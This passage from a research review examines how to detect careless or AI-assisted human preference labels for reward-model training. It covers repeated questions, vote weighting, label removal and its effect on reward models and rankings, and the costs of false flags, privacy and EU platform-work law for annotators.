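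Having an expert check ordinary labels is even less efficient. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels even an ideal checker would need to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from a partly careless one. On three of four preference datasets, the checker would need between 100 and 500 labels per annotator, because so many of the pairs were close. They remark that a company that could pay experts to check that many labels could hire them to do the labelling instead.

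### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose monitoring self-consistency instead, which means giving annotators some items twice and counting how often their answers match. This compares annotators only with themselves, so unusual tastes do no harm. In their model, c is again the share of items that the annotator judges carefully. Even careful answers sometimes change, so they add d, the share of careful judgements that are effectively coin flips. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

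P(same answer) = 1/2 + c × (1 − d)/2

An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items (c = 80%, d = 0) gives matching answers 90% of the time. So does an annotator who reads everything but has no settled preference on a fifth of the items (c = 100%, d = 20%). The check therefore cannot distinguish between the two.

A requester who knows d from other annotators can still estimate c, but the number of repeats needed rises steeply with d. The last column gives the approximate number of repeats needed to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on 20% of items, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

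| d | Matches if fully careful | Matches if guessing on 20% | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 30 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 82% | 200 |
| 0.64 | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |

The last row uses the 68% match rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and assumes that all ten people were careful. It is probably too pessimistic, since a forced choice would have stopped them from switching to "about the same". But it suggests that d may be substantial on real preferences.

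Liu, Wang and colleagues expect d to be small. In their calculations, self-consistency monitoring often needed fewer labels than expert checks, especially on datasets with many close pairs. But they combined existing datasets with assumed values of d and did not have annotators label anything twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats and a true match rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the check would reveal only severe problems. The requester should also reverse the order of the responses when an item is repeated. Otherwise, an annotator who always clicks on the left will appear perfectly consistent. Reversal does not catch someone who always picks the longer response.

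Telemetry could help explain why annotators change their answers. If an annotator's answers change mainly on comparisons they rushed, carelessness is the more likely cause. If they change just as often after long reading, the annotator probably has no firm preference. A developer could test this by logging behaviour on repeated items, which PreferRead did not include.

### How annotators respond to being checked

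Both papers by Liu and colleagues also examine what happens when annotators know that their pay depends on a check. If an annotator's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging it would fall exponentially as the requester added gold questions. But an annotator who can earn a bonus by passing has a reason to make only just enough effort to pass, which keeps them close to the pass mark, where the result remains uncertain.

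Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then cannot, in general, fall faster than in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. At that rate, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that if the company pays a pass-or-fail bonus, its loss from being unable to observe effort falls at the same slow rate. If pay rises steadily with the score, the loss falls in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. They prove that no other payment scheme can achieve a faster rate. These mathematical results assume annotators who dislike risk and respond rationally to pay, and neither paper tested them on real contracts.

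### What each check can show

In the table below, E marks a result from data on preferences or comparisons of AI responses. E\* marks a result from another kind of task or from simulated annotators, and R marks reasoning, including proofs.

| Source of the label | Telemetry | Gold questions | Repeated questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without reading | Very short times or unopened text, but many cases missed (E\*) | Errors, which go with worse ordinary labels (E) | Answers change about half the time (R) | Close to chance (R) |
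| Lack of knowledge | Can look like careful work (E\*) | Errors, if the questions cover the subject (R) | The same mistake may recur (R) | Low with experts, perhaps high among novices (R) |
| A tool fills in a fixed answer | Answers appear without clicks (E\*) | Errors where the fixed answer is wrong (R) | Reversing the order exposes it (R) | Close to chance (R) |
| An AI model makes the choice | Pasting and window changes, but little from a single click (E\*) | Probably passes (R) | Probably consistent (R) | Can be high until corrected for the model's own answers (E\*) |
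| Unclear question or request | Perhaps pauses and re-reading (R) | Nothing, because gold questions are clear by design (R) | Steady if the annotator keeps to one interpretation (R) | Low, with ambiguous requests involved in about a fifth of disagreements (E) |
| No settled preference | More switching between options (E) | Passes (E\*) | Answers change (E) | Low, but looks like a difference in taste (R) |
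| Sincere difference in taste | Similar reading coverage whether or not people agree (E) | Passes, if the questions avoid matters of taste (R) | Answers stay the same (R) | Low, especially on subjective topics (E) |

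## Weighting, removing and replacing suspect labels

A requester who has a quality score for each label can give low-scoring labels less weight in a vote, delete them, ask another annotator to judge the same items, or have a person review them. Weighting helps only if an item has several labels. Deleting labels also removes some good ones, so the detector must be right often enough to make up for that loss.

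Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that developers of reward models keep doubtful items but treat the model's scores on them as more uncertain, so that an AI system in training has less to gain from those scores. If the question itself was at fault, they suggest rewriting it and collecting the labels again.

### Weighting the votes

The behavioural model that Goyal and colleagues built for relevance judgements beat its baseline by only about three percentage points on single labels. They then used it to weight votes, counting each label in proportion to the model's confidence that it is correct. Suppose one worker labels a page relevant and two label it irrelevant, and the model's confidence is 0.9 in the first label and 0.4 in each of the others. A majority vote gives "irrelevant", but the weighted vote gives "relevant", by 0.9 to 0.8.

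Goyal and colleagues also excluded labels whose confidence fell below a threshold. If this would have left an item with no labels, they kept its highest-confidence label. With a threshold of 10%, weighted voting was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 64.9% for majority voting and 66.7% for the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each worker's error rates from agreement with other workers. Stricter thresholds made weighted voting less accurate because more items were left with a single label, losing the information in the other votes.

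The size of this gain is puzzling. Of the 2,294 items, 1,170 had only one label, so neither weighting nor filtering could change their results. The gain of 7.1 percentage points amounts to about 163 items, so accuracy on the other 1,124 items would have to rise by 14.5 points. If workers' errors were independent, even a method that chose the right answer whenever at least one worker had given it would gain only about 258 items over a majority vote with random tie-breaking. A model that barely beats the baseline on single labels is unlikely to achieve almost two thirds of that maximum.

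The comparison may have been too easy. The majority vote was slightly less accurate than an average single label (65.6%), perhaps because of how it broke ties. The test also split the data by item, so the model's training data included other work by the same annotators.

### Buying another label only where it is needed

Goyal and colleagues also used the predictions to decide when to pay for another label. After each label, a Markov decision process, which is a method for choosing between actions with costs and uncertain results, either buys another label or accepts the current answer. It relies on an estimate of q, the chance that the combined answer is right. For an odd number of labels n that are each right with probability p, this is

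q = sum of C(n, i) × p^(n − i) × (1 − p)^i, for i from 0 to (n − 1)/2

Here i is the number of wrong labels, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which labels are wrong. With three labels that are each right 70% of the time, q is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. Goyal and colleagues extended the formula to labels with different predicted accuracies. They set the target for q at 70% and the cost of a label at 0.05, so another label was worth buying only if its expected gain was more than five percentage points.

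In a test that replayed existing labels in random order, the process reached 67.4% accuracy with 3,626 labels, while a majority vote over all 3,984 reached 66.2%. The process therefore used 9% fewer labels. Every item needs at least one label, so only 1,690 labels could have been skipped, and the process skipped 21% of those.

| Labels available per item | Items | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of decision process | Labels saved |
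|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,124 | 66.5% | 70.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 468 | 70.1% | 70.9% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 94 | 68.0% | 64.5% | 20.7% |

With two labels available, the process collected almost all of them, so most of its 3.7-point gain must come from breaking ties by choosing the label with the higher confidence. That gain is a more believable estimate of how much behavioural data can improve a vote than the 14.5 points implied by the 72.0% figure.

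A developer who collects one label per preference comparison has no votes to weight. Telemetry could still help the developer choose which comparisons should get a second label. In another simulation, Goyal and colleagues always bought the next label for the item with the lowest estimated quality. Accuracy rose steadily, but it fluctuated when they went through the items in a fixed order.

### A worked example of removal

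Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels on comparisons in which careful annotators choose response A 90% of the time. One label in ten is careless, and careless annotators choose at random. A detector catches 70% of the careless labels and wrongly flags 10% of the careful ones.

The detector flags 16% of all labels, 70 of them careless and 90 careful, so only 44% of the flags are right. If the developer deletes the flagged labels, 840 remain, of which 30 are careless. This reduces the careless share from 10% to 3.6% but also removes a tenth of the careful labels.

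The share of labels for A is then

before removal: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

after removal: 0.964 × 90% + 0.036 × 50% = 88.6%

In the Bradley–Terry model, a share p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). The table also covers replacing each flagged label with a new one, assuming that a tenth of the new labels are careless too.

| Data | Labels used | Careless share | Labels for A | Score gap |
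|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 1,000 | 10% | 86.0% | 1.82 |
| Flagged labels removed | 840 | 3.6% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| Flagged labels replaced | 1,000, after buying 160 more | 4.6% | 88.2% | 2.01 |
| Careful labels only | – | 0% | 90.0% | 2.20 |

Removal recovers about 60% of the lost score gap, but it also leaves less data, which makes the estimate noisier. The standard error of the score gap is roughly 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of labels. In this example, removal makes the estimate more accurate on balance only if the developer starts with more than about 30 labels. A reward model learns from many similar comparisons at once, so it will usually have more than that.

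More than half of the deleted labels are careful, so 72.5% of all the deleted labels are for A. Giving them a lower weight in training, instead of deleting them, would keep some of that information. A developer who knows the share of careless labels, but not which ones they are, can correct the average directly: (86% − 5%)/0.9 = 90%. Random labels pull every preference towards 50% by the same proportion, so they weaken the preference for the better response without reversing it.

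### When the wrong flags are not random

The calculation assumes that the careful labels the detector wrongly flags are a random sample of all careful labels. But behaviour logs measure speed and activity, which vary with the item and the person, so the detector is likely to wrongly flag some items and people more often than others.

Clear choices are often quick, so suppose that all 90 wrongly flagged labels are quick choices of A. The share for A after removal is then 87.5% instead of 88.6%, so the filter achieves only a little more than half of the expected improvement. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of careful labels instead of 10%, and all of these were quick choices of A, removal would delete a quarter of the data and leave the share at 86.0%, the same as before.

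The wrong flags could also fall on one group of annotators, such as people who use tablets and so leave no pointer movements. Suppose this group supplies a fifth of the careful labels and is evenly divided between A and B, while everyone else chooses A, so that A's share of the careful labels is still 90%. If all 90 wrong flags fall on this group's labels, split evenly between A and B, the group loses half of its careful labels and the share for A rises to 92.9%.

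| Which careful labels the detector wrongly flags | Labels for A after removal | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| Quick choices of A | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| Labels from an evenly divided group | 92.9% | 2.56 |

The last case is the most dangerous because a developer who judged the filter by agreement would think it had worked. The remaining annotators agree more with each other, but the data now overstate the preference for A.

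Before deleting labels, a developer can check how often flagged labels match other annotators' labels on the same items. If the flagged labels contain random mistakes, they should match less often than unflagged labels but still more often than chance. If they match just as often, the detector is probably flagging a working style instead of carelessness. The developer should also compare flag rates between devices, languages and groups of annotators.

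### How much random labels harm a reward model

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after replacing some labels with random ones, and tested the models on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Share of random labels | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With no added noise, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3%. Making half of the labels random therefore lowered accuracy by less than nine points. The drop was uneven, and scores on safety questions stayed fairly high until every label was random.

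If the loss is roughly proportional to the share of random labels when that share is low, 10% random labels would lower the RewardBench score by about 1.6 points and 3.6% would lower it by about 0.6. A detector like the one in the worked example would then raise the score by about one point, minus whatever the model loses by training on less data. This estimate applies only to random labels. An annotator who always prefers the longer response, or copies a chatbot, adds a consistent bias that more data will not average out.

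Some estimates put the noise in existing datasets much higher than 10%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 39% for Helpful-Harmless and 48% for SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but only 3.6% for HelpSteer. The two high figures can't be shares of careless labels. A guess between two responses is wrong about half the time, so 78% of the Helpful-Harmless labels would have to be guesses for guessing to make 39% wrong. The Helpful-Harmless figure is close to the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowd workers, so it probably includes many close pairs and honest disagreements.

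### Removing inattentive annotators in a simulation

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, measured how filtering by attentiveness affects the final AI system. They wanted to use the choices that ordinary chatbot users make between two responses. Since nobody can give these users gold questions, Cai and Li proposed drawing the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Careful users should choose the stronger model's response more often than users who guess. If careful users choose it 74% of the time, for example, someone who guesses on half of the comparisons will choose it only 62% of the time. After 50 comparisons, the standard error for one user is almost seven percentage points, so individual estimates are rough.

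Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons. An existing reward model made the careful choices, and the rest were random. They then trained a language model directly on the choices of either all users or the 80% who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original one.

| Source of prompts | Simulated users | All users | Top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
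| UltraFeedback | 80% attentive, 20% mostly guessing | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Mixed, guessing on a quarter of items on average | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% attentive, 20% mostly guessing | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mixed, guessing on a quarter of items on average | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped each time, even though it removed a fifth of the data. In one setting, the win rate was 58% with no filter, 64% with the filter, and 67% with perfect knowledge of each user's attentiveness. The 67% is a rough upper limit for any detector of inattentive users in that setting, including one based on telemetry.

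The best cut-off depended on how many users were attentive. When most were, keeping 80% worked best and stricter filters left too little data. A stricter filter was better when more users guessed, but a developer with real users would not know how many were guessing. The simulated careful users also all had the same taste. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the experiment could not measure the harm from removing such people.

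### Weighting by agreement on real labels

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used real labels from MultiPref. Their method estimates how likely each annotator is to answer "A", "tie" or "B" for each of the three possible true preferences. Like the Dawid–Skene method, it alternates between estimating the true preferences from the labels and estimating the annotators' error rates from those preferences. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of giving the correct answer.

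The method then gives each comparison a weight based on how strongly reliable annotators agree. The weight is 0.88 if they are unanimous and 0.5 if they are evenly divided, so even the most disputed comparisons count for more than half as much as unanimous ones.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, directly on the preferences and measured how often it beat older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks.

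| Training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators counted equally | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Same, without the comparisons annotators were least confident about | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| Reliability method | 46.6% | 38.3% |
| Reliability method without the weights | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Weights without the reliability estimates | 42.5% | 35.8% |

Removing low-confidence comparisons helped a little, and the reliability method helped more. Some of the method's gain may also come from removal, because the researchers dropped all ties before training. The method classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so it left 1,753 fewer comparisons for training. It did not always help. With the same type of training, a stronger base model's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

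All of this relies on agreement between annotators, so an annotator with unusual tastes gets a low reliability score. The lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to annotators with very few labels, whose reliability the method could not estimate well. Telemetry might be most useful for these annotators, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Filters that remove difficult comparisons

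Agreement can also be a poor basis for choosing training data. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of movements by a simulated walking figure. The researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or a random 100, and used these models to teach the figure to stand, walk and run. The figure scored 1 if it did as well as one trained with the true reward.

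| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

On two of the three tasks, choosing the pairs with the most agreement was clearly worse than choosing pairs at random. Both methods used the same amount of data, so a shortage can't explain the result. A reward model may learn less about small differences from easy pairs. A telemetry filter that removed slow, hesitant labels could have the same effect on text, since hesitation is common when two responses are close.

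Several recent methods use a model to decide which labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with a reward model's predictions, which were 25% of Helpful-Harmless and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. AI systems trained on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that training a reward model on only the more robust pairs in Helpful-Harmless led to a better AI system than training it on the full set. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps labels that match its current reward model's predictions and uses a language model to relabel the rest.

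These results show that changing or removing suspect labels can improve training, but the original labels weren't necessarily careless, because a reward model's predictions also conflict with the labels of people who have minority tastes. Telemetry could distinguish some careless labels from these sincere ones. A label that contradicts the reward model's prediction is a better candidate for removal if the annotator spent two seconds on a long comparison than if they spent two minutes reading it.

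### Effects on rankings of AI systems

Careless votes can matter more in a ranking than in training, because neighbouring systems often have almost equal scores. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) simulated random votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). When 10% of votes were random, two of the three models it examined moved by five places. A weak model that wins 30% of its comparisons would win 32% if a tenth of its votes became random, which could lift it past close rivals whose votes had not changed.

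Removing votes can also change a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that deleting 0.003% of the votes changed the order at the top of Chatbot Arena. It found similar weaknesses in rankings for vision, web design and search. This is a worst case, since deleting so few votes at random would rarely change the order. But a telemetry filter might delete thousands of times as many, and not at random. For example, a fixed minimum response time would delete more votes on models that write short answers. A platform that filters votes this way should publish the ranking with and without the flagged votes.

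### How dataset builders remove annotators now

The video benchmark SLVMEval combines a simple form of telemetry with other evidence. Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *SLVMEval*, asked workers in Japan to compare long videos with versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse. They looked for three warning signs:

- completion times that were extremely short for the length of the videos, for example consistently among the fastest 10%
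- repeated disagreement on easy cases, where four out of five workers gave the same answer
- accuracy of 20% or less over many tasks on which most workers reached about 80%

Some workers will always be among the fastest 10%, however careful the group is, so excluding workers for speed alone would be unfair. Matsuda and colleagues reviewed by hand the workers who showed several of the signs, and barred those they judged unreliable from later tasks. They excluded 227 workers in a project with 736 participants. They do not estimate how many exclusions were mistakes.

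The page also disabled the damage-rating buttons until the worker had moved the video to the damaged part and confirmed that they had checked it. This makes skipping harder, but a worker could still jump to that part and confirm without watching.

The project combined its ratings in a way that made careless workers especially harmful. The researchers dropped a video pair if even one of its five raters said the damage had failed. If 10% of ratings were random choices among the three options, about 16% of good pairs would be dropped by chance. A majority vote would have been far less sensitive to a single careless rating.

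Other projects rely on answers instead of behaviour:

| Dataset | Reasons for removal | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) | Failed gold questions, the same answer on over 80% of tasks, disagreement with the majority in over 60% of cases, then low agreement within a questionnaire | 62% of 1.15 million annotations |
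| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) | Failed quality checks, poor written justifications, pasted text, suspected AI use | More than 350 annotators |
| *Omni-Reward* (2025) | No consensus on the preferred output | 15% of samples |

In the virtual try-on project, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550 after filtering. This is weak evidence that the labels improved, because two of the filters removed annotations for disagreement, which automatically raises alpha. In the project on pluralism, annotators justified 28% of their choices in writing and auditors rated the quality of the justifications, a check that doesn't penalise unusual tastes.

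### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a reward model trained on telemetry-filtered preference labels with one trained on the unfiltered labels. Chang and colleagues came closest when they removed 24 workers after checking reading records and written summaries, but they did not train any models with those workers' data included. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or "abnormal annotator behaviors", which it does not define. It later used only the 291 judgements in which people had called one response much better for training, and does not report results without the first filter.

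A proper test would need a third reward model, trained after deleting the same number of labels at random. Without it, the harm from training on less data could hide any benefit of removing suspect labels. MultiPref includes annotation times and annotator identities, so researchers could run a version of this test by removing labels given too quickly for the length of the text.

The test would also need many repeated training runs. The estimate from the random-label experiment suggests a gain of about one percentage point if 10% of labels are careless. On the same dataset, Kaufmann and colleagues trained each version of their reward model 30 times, and a difference of 0.6 points could still have been due to chance.

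## What logging and false flags cost annotators

When a developer deletes a careful label by mistake, the developer loses one data point, but the annotator who gave it can lose the payment, a clean record and access to later work. How much the annotator loses depends on the platform's rules.

### From a flag to lost work

Researchers on Prolific can refuse to pay for submissions they reject. Under the rules in Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, participants with too many rejections are removed from the platform. Researchers may reject a submission for speed only if its completion time is at least three standard deviations below the mean. They may not reject anyone for slowness, for spending too little time on one page, or for missing an accuracy threshold they set themselves. They can exclude such data from their analysis but must still pay for it. A suspiciously short time on one comparison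 would therefore justify dropping the label but not withholding payment.

This speed rule is lenient. If a study takes ten minutes on average with a standard deviation of four minutes, the limit is minus two minutes, so nobody can break it. Prolific also rejects some very fast submissions automatically, using a different test. Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?* describes this test as based on how far a time falls below the study's median, but gives no threshold. Participants can ask support staff to overturn an automatic rejection. If a researcher rejected them for speed, they must first message the researcher and wait up to seven days for a reply.

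Prolific has its own telemetry, which it calls authenticity checks. One looks for signs, such as pasting and switching tabs, that a chatbot was used to answer an open question. The other looks for scripted behaviour on any type of question. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, both are on by default in AI Task Builder, its tool for AI data tasks. Prolific advises against the chatbot check when a task requires outside sources. That advice might rule out the check for a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, whose annotators may search the web before they write a justification.

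Prolific first warns a flagged participant. Repeated flags can lead to a temporary restriction, which support staff cannot lift or shorten. A person reviews the case before Prolific puts an account on hold. Prolific tells participants that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions. If these errors were independent, someone who honestly completed 100 checked submissions would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag and a 12% chance of at least two. In practice, someone whose habits resemble cheating probably has them in every study, so some people would get far more false flags and most would get none. If only 1% of submissions involve AI, as Sehgal and colleagues found, more than a third of the flags would be wrong even if the check caught every real case.

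Appen, a data-labelling company, lets requesters set a minimum time per page, called a "speed trap". Annotators who go faster than this are flagged and get no new work unless someone removes the flag, according to Appen's *Product Release Notes* (2026). Appen also expects annotators to keep up a minimum completion rate on tasks that list one, according to *How much time should I spend on each task?* on CrowdGen, its site for annotators. Annotators can therefore get into trouble for working too fast or too slowly.

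Some systems hide the reason for a rejection. Code published by the Niv Lab, which runs online psychology experiments, gives flagged Prolific participants a decoy completion code and sends flagged Mechanical Turk workers to an error page. Someone who sees a technical error does not know there is a decision to appeal. The lab's ethics rules limit the harm, because researchers cannot reject anyone who has worked for more than ten minutes and must pay them in proportion to their time.

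Rejections also limit an annotator's future work, because many requesters accept only people with high approval rates. De Langis and colleagues, for example, required at least 95%. Two wrong rejections barely change the rate of an annotator with 1,000 submissions, but they lower the rate of an annotator with 20 submissions to 90%. That annotator then needs 20 approvals in a row to get back to 95%, all from requesters who accept a lower rate. False flags therefore hurt new annotators most, and these are also the annotators for whom telemetry is most useful.

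CloudResearch's *Should I Reject This Participant?* defends rejection because cheats otherwise keep their good reputations and continue to cheat. It cites research showing that Mechanical Turk workers with low reputations were much more likely to give random answers. This argument is reasonable when the evidence against a worker is strong. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) recommends separating near-certain fraud, such as impossible completion times, from cases that are only suspicious. It describes wrongly withholding a real participant's payment as an ethical harm. A requester can also pay for part of the work, as Neevo does in promising to pay annotators for whatever they did correctly (*What does "work didn’t meet quality standards" mean?*).

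Losing an account is worse than losing one payment. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) estimates that crowd workers spend about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks to qualify for better-paid ones. A permanent ban wastes that effort. Computer Weekly describes a 68-year-old man who could not buy food or pay rent after Mechanical Turk suspended his account. Organisers at Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group, said that Amazon did not make the reasons clear and that workers could not reach anyone who could fix the problem. Some also lost access to money they had already earned, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work*. Both reports concern account suspensions in general rather than telemetry flags, but a suspension based on a wrong flag would do the same damage. Mechanical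 Turk's rules no longer matter for new projects because Amazon announced that it would close the platform on 30 September 2026 (TechRadar, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*).

### Who gets the false flags

A low average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) reports a test in which Prolific had 125 people and five AI agents complete a survey. People averaged 85 pointer movements per page, while most agents made between six and ten. A detector based on pointer behaviour caught 94% of the agents' submissions and wrongly flagged 4% of the people, about five of them. Like people on touch screens, those who use a screen reader or only a keyboard make few pointer movements, so this kind of detector could mistake them for software.

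Prolific's own bot check wrongly flagged none of the 125 people, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as about 2.4%. Prolific had also recruited only people with the highest approval ratings, which would tend to exclude anyone whose rating earlier checks had unfairly lowered. Gordon gives no results by age, disability or device.

Prolific advises researchers not to use the bot check in studies that require accessibility tools or a tablet. This advice does not protect participants who use a screen reader in other studies, because the researcher usually doesn't know they use one.

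The following mistakes are plausible given what the logs record, but they are not measured results:

| Annotator | Effect on the log | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a screen reader or only a keyboard | Few or no pointer movements | Looks like software, or like someone who did not read |
| Dictates the justification | Long text with few key presses | Looks like pasted text |
| Has a tremor or limited hand control | More corrections and longer times | Looks hesitant, or runs out of time |
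| Reads in a second language | Slow reading, and text copied into a translator | Looks distracted, or like a chatbot user |
| Has a slow connection | Loading time counts as response time | Looks slow, or passes a minimum time without reading |

The dictation problem would affect the tool in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which flagged people who pressed unusually few keys for the length of their answers. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final answer by hand, which might reveal some false flags but not necessarily explain them.

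Slowness can also raise an annotator's predicted quality. The model that Pei and colleagues trained on box drawing predicted higher quality when people took longer, so it might overrate someone slowed by a motor impairment.

There is some evidence that groups behave differently. Rzeszotarski and Kittur cite a 2008 study by Hurst and colleagues, *Automatically detecting pointing performance*, as an example of predicting age and cognitive impairment from event logs. Such predictions can succeed only if age or impairment affects how people use the page. If groups do differ in this way, a detector trained mostly on one group may be less accurate for another.

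No published study appears to have tested whether a telemetry detector for annotation work wrongly flags some groups more often than others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-flag rates of 5% and 15%, a study would need about 140 careful annotators from each group, which is more people than Prolific's test had in total.

### What else the log reveals

The research on age and impairment also raises a privacy problem, because a requester who collects logs to check for carelessness could learn things that annotators never chose to disclose. Rzeszotarski and Kittur cite other studies that used event logs to detect gender differences in problem solving and to estimate people's skill.

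Logs of individual key presses are even more sensitive. Suppose an annotator starts typing a private message into the justification box, notices the mistake and deletes it. The message doesn't appear in the submitted text, but a log that records which keys the annotator pressed still contains every letter.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur warned in 2011 that a logging script can send sensitive data without the user noticing. They chose an upload button partly for this reason, but pointed out that the technique works without one. The button can weaken quality control because careless workers can decline to share the log. If the requester refuses to pay workers who decline, they no longer have a real choice.

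Prolific's approach falls between an upload button and secret logging. Prolific tells participants that its checks look at how they complete a study and do not read their answers. The participant page does not list the signals, but researchers can read in Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* that they include pointer movement, typing speed, copying and pasting, and switching tabs. A participant who uses assistive software would need that list to judge the risk of a false flag.

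### Recording less

Many checks do not need the raw events. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording only how people enter text, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. A requester can find answers with too few key presses using only the number of key presses and the length of the answer. A 200-character justification with 15 key presses is suspicious regardless of which keys they were. The script can calculate both totals in the browser and send nothing else.

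Storing totals instead of event sequences may reduce accuracy only slightly on reading tasks, since sequences barely improved on totals and times in the relevance experiment by Goyal and colleagues. When behaviour on separate parts of a page matters, as it did for drawing boxes, the script can calculate totals for each part.

Totals and averages are still personal data, and an average pointer speed might hint at someone's age. Deleting the raw events also removes evidence an annotator could use in an appeal, such as proof that a long pause came before the choice rather than after it. A requester could keep the events, without recording which keys were pressed, until the appeal period ends and then delete them.

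### European law in December 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone it covers to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. If a company makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, adds rules for platforms that organise paid work. Its definition of automated monitoring covers electronic systems that help evaluate people's work, so it includes behavioural telemetry. The directive's rules on personal data protect self-employed people as well as employees.

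| Article | Requirement | Effect on telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Platforms may not process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, infer disability or health, or collect data outside work | No inference of cognitive impairment from event logs |
| 8 | Platforms must ask workers for their views when assessing the risks to personal data | Annotators have a say in how the platform assesses logging |
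| 9 | Platforms must explain in writing what they monitor and why, by the first working day at the latest | No secret logging |
| 10 | A human being must decide whether to restrict, suspend or close an account | A flag cannot suspend anyone automatically |
| 11 | Platforms must give written reasons for refusing payment, and answer a request for review within two weeks | Annotators can find out about a flag and challenge it |

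The maximum fine for breaking these rules is the same as for serious GDPR violations. The directive does not define "psychological state", so the rules' exact scope is unclear. A score for inattention or fatigue might be illegal, but a record of how long someone spent on a page probably is not.

The European Union states in the directive's introductory recitals that platforms should not rely on workers' consent, because people who depend on a platform for work often cannot refuse freely. An upload button like the one from 2011 would therefore not be enough to make a platform's logging lawful, and the platform would need another legal basis under the GDPR. The recitals also list keystrokes among the features that can yield biometric data. A platform may not identify an annotator by comparing their typing rhythm with a database of many people, but it may check whether the rhythm matches that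 person's own earlier typing, if other data protection law allows it.

Under the directive's recitals, any limit on a person's access to tasks is a restriction of their account. If the directive applies to Appen and Prolific, stopping new work or imposing a timed restriction without a human decision would appear to break Article 10.

It is uncertain how many annotators the directive covers. The recitals call crowdwork platforms "a type of online digital labour platform" and give tagging as an example of their tasks, which suggests that many labelling platforms are included. But recitals do not create binding rules by themselves, and each platform must still meet the definition, which requires it to organise the work. This excludes sites that only display job advertisements. A platform for research participants might argue that answering a study is not work.

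It is also unclear whether the directive covers requesters who install their own logger. Its duties fall on the platform, including when an outside company processes data for it. A university or AI developer that records behaviour on its own page, for its own purposes, may have to follow only the GDPR. The directive applies only to work done in the European Union, so it covers an annotator in Spain who works for an American platform but not one in Kenya who works for a European platform.

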